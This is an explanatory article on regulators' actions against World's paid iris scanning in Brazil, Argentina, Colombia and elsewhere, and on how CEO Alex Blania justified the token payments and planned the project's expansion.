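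The two sides also disagreed about the letter's purpose. The company said it was describing a separate activity and wanted the ANPD to confirm that it had no concerns, not to lift the measure. Sabbat treated the letter as another attempt to reopen the decision, because approval would have made the order ineffective. The company therefore had to show that its new model removed the risk, and he found too little evidence that it did.

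The board rejected the proposal by three votes to none when voting closed on 4 August, according to ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 17/2025* (2025). The company could fairly complain that the authority's own experts had found its scheme compliant. But it had also been told three times that World could scan any number of Brazilians without paying anyone, and each time it either proposed another version that included payment or stopped scanning.

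### What happened to the inspection?

The board sent the case back to the inspection staff. Sabbat complained that the company's repeated redesigns were slowing down the staff, who still had to examine its anonymisation methods, its safeguards for users and whether it used the data only for its stated purposes. The votes therefore do not settle whether secret shares of an iris code are personal data in Brazil.

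No final decision in the inspection appears to be public as of late 2026. It is unclear whether World has resumed scanning in Brazil. According to Sabbat, World had stopped operating there by July 2025. The ban on payment would not have prevented it from resuming scans without payment.

São Paulo's city council also opened an inquiry, known as the CPI da Íris, in May 2025 and later extended it by 120 days, according to Biometric Update's *Brazilian parliamentary commission extends investigation into Tools for Humanity*. Over 23 meetings, the inquiry examined what Tools for Humanity had done in the city and heard witnesses including the company's operations chief and its head of public policy in Brazil. On 7 April 2026, all seven members approved a final report that found irregularities in the scanning, according to Correio da Manhã's *CPI da Íris aprova relatório final e aponta irregularidades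 em coletas* (2026).

State prosecutors used that report to sue Tools for Humanity and Amazon's Brazilian cloud company on 21 July 2026. They accuse the companies of misleading advertising, exploiting vulnerable consumers and obtaining defective consent (Albuquerque, 2026, *Ministério Público processa empresas por escaneamento de íris*). The prosecutors say that World gave people between R$300 and R$700 each, and sought them out near metro stations and public service offices. They also allege that it did not clearly tell people about the project's commercial purpose, or that their data would go abroad and might be stored on Amazon's servers.

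The prosecutors want the court to ban paid iris scanning permanently, order the irreversible deletion of the data and award at least R$240 million in collective damages. That is R$600 for each of the 400,000 people scanned, about what World had offered them. The prosecutors also want World to stop scanning people in return for any benefit until a court-appointed expert has examined the system.

The prosecutors' most serious allegation is that World kept rewarding people through benefits inside the app after the ANPD had ordered it to stop. This seems to conflict with the ANPD's finding in February 2025 that the company had complied. Both could be true if the benefits began later, or if the prosecutors are counting tokens that World still owed to people it had already scanned. The request to suspend new scans suggests that the prosecutors thought paid scanning was continuing or might return,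 but it does not show that paid scanning was continuing.

Tools for Humanity answered that it keeps no biometric databases of Brazilians. It said it processes the data locally and splits it into fragments, which go to academic institutions abroad and are not retained once the person's digital identity has been verified (Gonçalves, 2026, *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas*). The claim that the fragments are not retained is puzzling, since World needs them to detect second registrations. The company may have meant only that it does not hold them itself. Amazon's Brazilian company said it had found no accounts belonging to the entities under investigation, and that whichever international Amazon unit had signed the contract would be responsible for any access to the data.

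### Argentina, Colombia and other neighbours

World kept expanding in Argentina under a national government that Blania openly admires. The national data protection authority opened an inquiry in August 2023, shortly after the launch, but the inquiry is not known to have led to a ban.

In 2024 the province of Buenos Aires fined the Worldcoin Foundation 194 million pesos, roughly $200,000, over unfair clauses in its user contract. This was a consumer protection case, so the province did not need to decide whether an iris code is personal data or whether payment makes consent invalid. World could meet this kind of objection by rewriting its terms. The fine came to about ten cents for each Argentine who had signed up by October 2024.

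Colombia's Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, which enforces data protection and consumer law, reportedly ordered World in 2025 to permanently stop processing sensitive data in the country. Such an order would be much stricter than Brazil's, because World could not continue scanning even if it stopped paying people in tokens.

CriptoNoticias also lists Mexico, Chile, Peru and Ecuador among the countries where World's operations have been questioned, but that doesn't mean their regulators have ordered World to change anything.

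## How did Alex Blania explain the conflicts and plan World's expansion?

Blania has discussed regulators in general since 2023, in interviews and speeches on wider subjects, but he does not appear to have commented publicly on the orders in Hong Kong, Brazil, Indonesia or the Philippines. The Foundation responded in Hong Kong, and Liu's *Why Hongkongers should protect biometric data* attributed to Altman the claim that World operated lawfully there. The company issued statements in Brazil, two executives and a spokesperson replied in Indonesia, and a representative of the local operator replied in the Philippines.

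### From "nothing to worry about" to regret

In September 2023, two months after the launch and a month after Kenya suspended the project, Blania told the crypto outlet BlockBeats that World had "nothing to worry about" from privacy regulators because it had built all its processes around privacy. He called the regulators' questions understandable, given how many people were signing up (full interview in Jack, Joyce and Kaori, 2023, *Dialogue with Worldcoin CEO*).

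Blania was more wary of cryptocurrency regulators. He said some countries were hostile to cryptocurrency and World would avoid them. This was a poor forecast for Asia and Latin America, where privacy regulators issued most of the orders against World.

Blania also said that before entering a country, the company analysed all the local laws, worked with local consultants and sometimes modified the product. To explain why expansion cost so much, he gave the example of Hong Kong, where he said a launch would require teams to handle "ten different things in parallel". However, inspectors who began visiting the city's scanning sites three months later found that the consent form had no Chinese version.

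His tone had changed by 10 May 2024, twelve days before the Hong Kong order. In the Buenos Aires Times' *Alex Blania* (2024), he said the team should have visited countries before launching there, to explain the project to governments, regulators, the media and citizens. He said nobody had expected so many people to join so fast, and added, "if I could go back in time I would change that."

Surprise at the demand only partly excuses the company. Blania had told Jack and colleagues that it ran tests in every major region before the launch, to learn what problems it might face and how many people would join. It tested mainly in Portugal, Argentina, Chile and Kenya. A trial can underestimate demand, and Blania said the response in Tokyo astonished him. But the company could have talked to regulators in Argentina and Kenya when it tested its device there.

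In a Bloomberg interview in 2024, Blania said the company was making changes to comply with the Spanish and Portuguese regulators' demands, according to PYMNTS's *Worldcoin Explores Partnership With OpenAI Amid Regulatory Pressure*. That September he told reporters in Seoul that "everything we care about at this point is distribution" and the number of verified users. The report, *Worldcoin seeks Facebook-like scale for global reach, CEO Alex Blania says* (2024), quotes Damien Kieran, the company's privacy chief, as saying of the regulators that the technology required "a lot of education".

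At a summit of the International Association of Privacy Professionals in April 2025, Blania urged companies to work closely with regulators as they develop products and said that agencies needed more engineers (IAPP, 2025). Altman, who joined by video, attributed people's worries to the technology being new.

The record partly supports Blania's point about engineers. An engineer might have asked Hong Kong's privacy commissioner how staff at a counter would notice someone signing up twice. But the Bavarian authority examined the system in great technical detail and still ruled against World, so technical expertise doesn't guarantee that a regulator will agree with the company.

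### Are the tokens payment for a scan?

Blania told the Buenos Aires Times that "we are actually not seeking anything in return" for the tokens, and that World was not in the business of selling data. In October 2024, according to La Nación, he said the tokens "no son una compensación" (are not compensation) but an automatic payment to every member of the network for taking part. After Brazil's order the company went further, saying there was "absolutely no exchange of money or tokens" when someone verifies World ID. Biometric Update's *World rebukes coverage of Brazil’s ban on offering crypto for biometrics* called that argument semantic.

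Blania's version is reasonable. World can issue the credential without the token, as it did in the United States while it withheld WLD there. If it sells no data, the tokens are not the price of something it resells. TBPN Digest's *Alex Blania on Worldcoin's US launch* (2025), an interview summary without a transcript, reports his explanation that an identity network is worthless while it is small, so World gives early members a share of the network before they can do much with it. On this view, a new user is more like a founding member of a cooperative than someone selling biometric data.

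But this explanation also makes the tokens an inducement to be scanned, and the summary itself describes them as an incentive to join early. Blania told Jack and colleagues that the paper by Altman that first drew him to the project already called for "substantial incentives to grow the network". The regulators in Brazil and the Philippines asked what made people agree, and someone who agrees in order to get a valuable token has the same motive whether World calls the token compensation or ownership.

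TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now* describes two people in Seoul in spring 2025 who treated the tokens as payment for a scan. Wu Ruijun, a 20-year-old student, accepted the privacy disclosure without reading it and said afterwards, "I just came for the money." Cho Jeong-yeon, 75, watched a friend being scanned but declined because the reward was not enough for her to give up part of her identity. Two people cannot show how common either attitude was. But Wu was scanned about half a year after South Korea fined the project for failing to inform users properly, and still said nobody had explained the privacy policy.

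Critics also dispute how World chose its first markets. Fatemeh Fannizadeh, general counsel of the Anoma Foundation, told DL News that the project went where people needed small amounts of money and would part with their data more easily. Blania had said that World chose Lisbon for its many crypto developers, Argentina and Chile for their rapid adoption of cryptocurrency, and Kenya for its technology industry and stable democracy. His explanation fits Portugal better than Fannizadeh's does, but both could be true of Argentina and Kenya.

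His statement that World seeks nothing in return is the hardest to defend, because World benefits when people join. Every sign-up makes the network larger, which in theory raises the value of WLD. About a quarter of all the tokens go to the company's backers and staff, including Blania, who told TIME, "I'm really excited to make a lot of money." He may have meant only that World does not sell people's data.

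### Does cryptography answer the privacy objection?

Blania based his argument on two techniques. He told the Buenos Aires Times that splitting the iris code between servers means no central server compares the codes, and that zero-knowledge proofs let people use World ID without revealing who they are. He thought the proofs were more important. Even if he were lying or the company made a mistake, he said, a person's World ID would remain disconnected from their account.

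Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, gave the design some independent support. In March 2024 he wrote that World had been "taking the privacy critiques seriously" and collecting less and less data, according to AlexaBlockchain. The proofs limit what outsiders learn, and two sites cannot use World ID to work out that they share a customer. At the privacy summit, Blania said that users are "fully anonymous to the platform", which fairly describes that protection.

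The regulators were mostly concerned with what World collects and keeps. When TIME's reporter looked into deleting his data, he learned that the company would erase the code on his phone but not the pieces derived from it, so an Orb would still recognise him if he came back. Kieran defended this as necessary to stop repeat sign-ups.

Blania also said in May 2024 that users did not need to rely on a third party. The project's own subsidiaries still ran the servers then, so users had to trust the project. His description became more accurate in 2025, when outside institutions took over, but users now have to trust those institutions not to combine the pieces of data they hold.

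Encryption cannot settle whether World should take the images at all, or whether people understood what they agreed to. Hong Kong's regulator called the collection "unnecessary and excessive", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong orders crypto project Worldcoin to halt operations in city* (2024). Blania had given a better answer to that charge eight months earlier. He told Jack and colleagues that World had to expect constant fraud and that "we cannot even trust the personnel operating the devices". If so, an operator looking at someone cannot replace the Orb's scan. The Foundation did not make this point in the reply quoted in Wang's *Crypto barred for unfair facial iris data collection*.

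### Would earlier explanation have prevented the conflicts?

Blania said he would meet regulators first if he could start again, though he did not claim that this would have prevented every dispute. It probably would have helped in some places. If the Hong Kong regulator had seen the consent form before the launch, it could have asked for a Chinese version. Protos' *Hong Kong bans WorldCoin, but for how long?* (2024) suggested that the ban there might not be permanent. South Korea raised similar objections, and the project continued there after paying a fine.

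Indonesia is a test of the idea, because a company spokesperson said that World began discussions with officials and worked to educate the public before launching there, according to COIN360. Hadi (2025) reported in *Govt suspends Sam Altman’s biometric identity project over legal concerns* that the ministry suspended the registration certificates for both Worldcoin and World ID. If the spokesperson is right, the talks did not prevent the suspension or ensure that the right local company held the certificate. The spokesperson did not say what World told the officials or how they responded, so the talks may have been superficial.

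In Brazil, explanation made little difference, because the data protection authority understood World's proposals and objected to paying people for scans. A meeting before the launch might have revealed the disagreement sooner, so that fewer people were scanned on disputed terms, but it would not have resolved it unless World had agreed to stop paying.

### Governments as partners

While regulators were investigating, Blania was trying to recruit governments. In spring 2024 he and Altman met Malaysian leaders, including the prime minister, and Blania talked with the digital ministry, according to The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin meets Malaysian leaders*. In August the state research body MIMOS signed a memorandum with Tools for Humanity, the Foundation and the Malaysian company MYEG.

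Under the memorandum, World would offer iris verification in Malaysia. The parties might also make Orbs jointly and connect World's blockchain to Malaysia's national one, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Worldcoin and MIMOS to Bring Digital Proof of Humanness to Malaysia* (2024). By the end of January 2025, World was testing a passport-based credential in Malaysia and three other countries, and offering extra WLD to people who added one, Biometric Update reported. It is unclear whether anyone has made Orbs in Malaysia. The government has meanwhile funded its own scheme, MyDigital ID, and wants 15 million people registered by the end of 2026, according to UNESCAP (2025).

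Malaysia is not among the five Asian jurisdictions that acted against World, which is some evidence for Blania's view that meeting governments first helps. Thailand is evidence against it, because investigators there have included in their inquiry a memorandum between the digital ministry and an investment vehicle that they link to World.

In October 2024 Blania said he was talking to several governments, including Argentina's, and that the talks with Taiwan were the most advanced. He wanted governments to use World's protocol in their own identity systems and said World did not aim to replace their passports, La Nación reported. World announced its Taiwanese launch on 28 May 2025, according to mashdigi's *World, a startup founded by the CEO of OpenAI*. It opened a retail-style space lined with Orbs in Taipei, according to Biometric Update, rather than a public identity service. In December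 2025 Taiwan's digital ministry launched its own identity wallet, which keeps people's credentials on their phones without a central government database, according to Nationality For All's *Taiwan*. It is unclear whether Blania's talks influenced the wallet.

Blania wanted governments to adopt the system but not to control it. In May 2024 he said that governments sometimes lacked the competence to build such a system. A year later he warned that requiring government ID for internet access could let a state track every page a person visits. A government that can store credentials on phones by itself may see little reason to depend on a foreign company's device.

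Argentina was friendlier to the project. Blania and Altman met President Javier Milei in California in May 2024, and in October Blania announced that the company would open its first permanent sites in Buenos Aires and Mexico. Asked why Buenos Aires was chosen, he cited a favourable "clima político y económico" (political and economic climate) and Argentines' interest in the token. He did not say that the site was a response to regulators elsewhere. The province of Buenos Aires also fined the project that year. Fabian Bodensteiner, who ran World's European business, also gave commercial reasons for favouring other regions over Europe, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin pivots away from Europe amid tangle of GDPR problems*.

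### Waiting for the United States

Blania said that regulators had determined the timing of World's entry into the United States. In the July 2023 launch letter, he and Altman described WLD as something people received "simply for being human" where the law allowed. Weiss reported that they hoped the unclear American rules would change. In a March 2025 interview, Blania told TIME that Altman was "a very high profile target", so they had decided to "let other companies fight that fight" and enter once the regulatory situation was clear. He credited President Trump, whose administration had loosened enforcement against crypto companies.

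World launched in six American cities on 30 April 2025 and planned to install 7,500 Orbs across the country within a year. The launch was consistent with Blania's stated policy in 2023 of staying out of countries hostile to cryptocurrency. That policy concerned the regulation of tokens, and he did not present the American launch as a way to escape privacy regulators in Asia or Latin America.

The company needed the growth. It had hoped to verify 50 million people by the end of 2025. In spring 2025, with 12 million verified, Blania conceded that it was well behind schedule. By February 2026 it had reached only about a third of its target.

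### Zoom, banks and offices

World also needed more places where people could use their IDs. In May 2025 Blania said the network was moving from token incentives towards practical uses, according to TBPN Digest. Match Group, which owns Tinder, and the gaming company Razer had announced plans to use World's verification, and he said the heads of other large consumer platforms had begun contacting him. In July 2026 the Foundation sold $52 million of WLD, which buyers could not immediately resell, to fund the expansion of World ID on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign, according to *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026).

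On 18 October 2026, Blania presented a set of tools for banks and financial firms at the Money20/20 conference. It combines the World ID app with a check for deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) on Zoom calls and a way for people to let AI agents act under their credentials. *World launches World ID suite for banks* (Abrams, 2026) noted that World named Bain Capital and VanEck Funds as design partners but did not name a bank that was using the product. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) described the two firms as adopting the technology, which may overstate their progress.

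Blania does not appear to have linked these business products to regulators. In 2024, however, he told Bloomberg that a possible partnership with OpenAI could help World comply with data protection law and win regulators' acceptance, according to CriptoNoticias. According to the same article, he also linked World's new blockchain partly to "regulatory complexities". In Seoul a few months later, he explained the blockchain by saying that World had outgrown the network it was using.

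Financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees who have not yet been scanned, according to Nusca. An employee might not want tokens, but could find it harder to refuse an employer than to walk past an Orb in a shopping centre.
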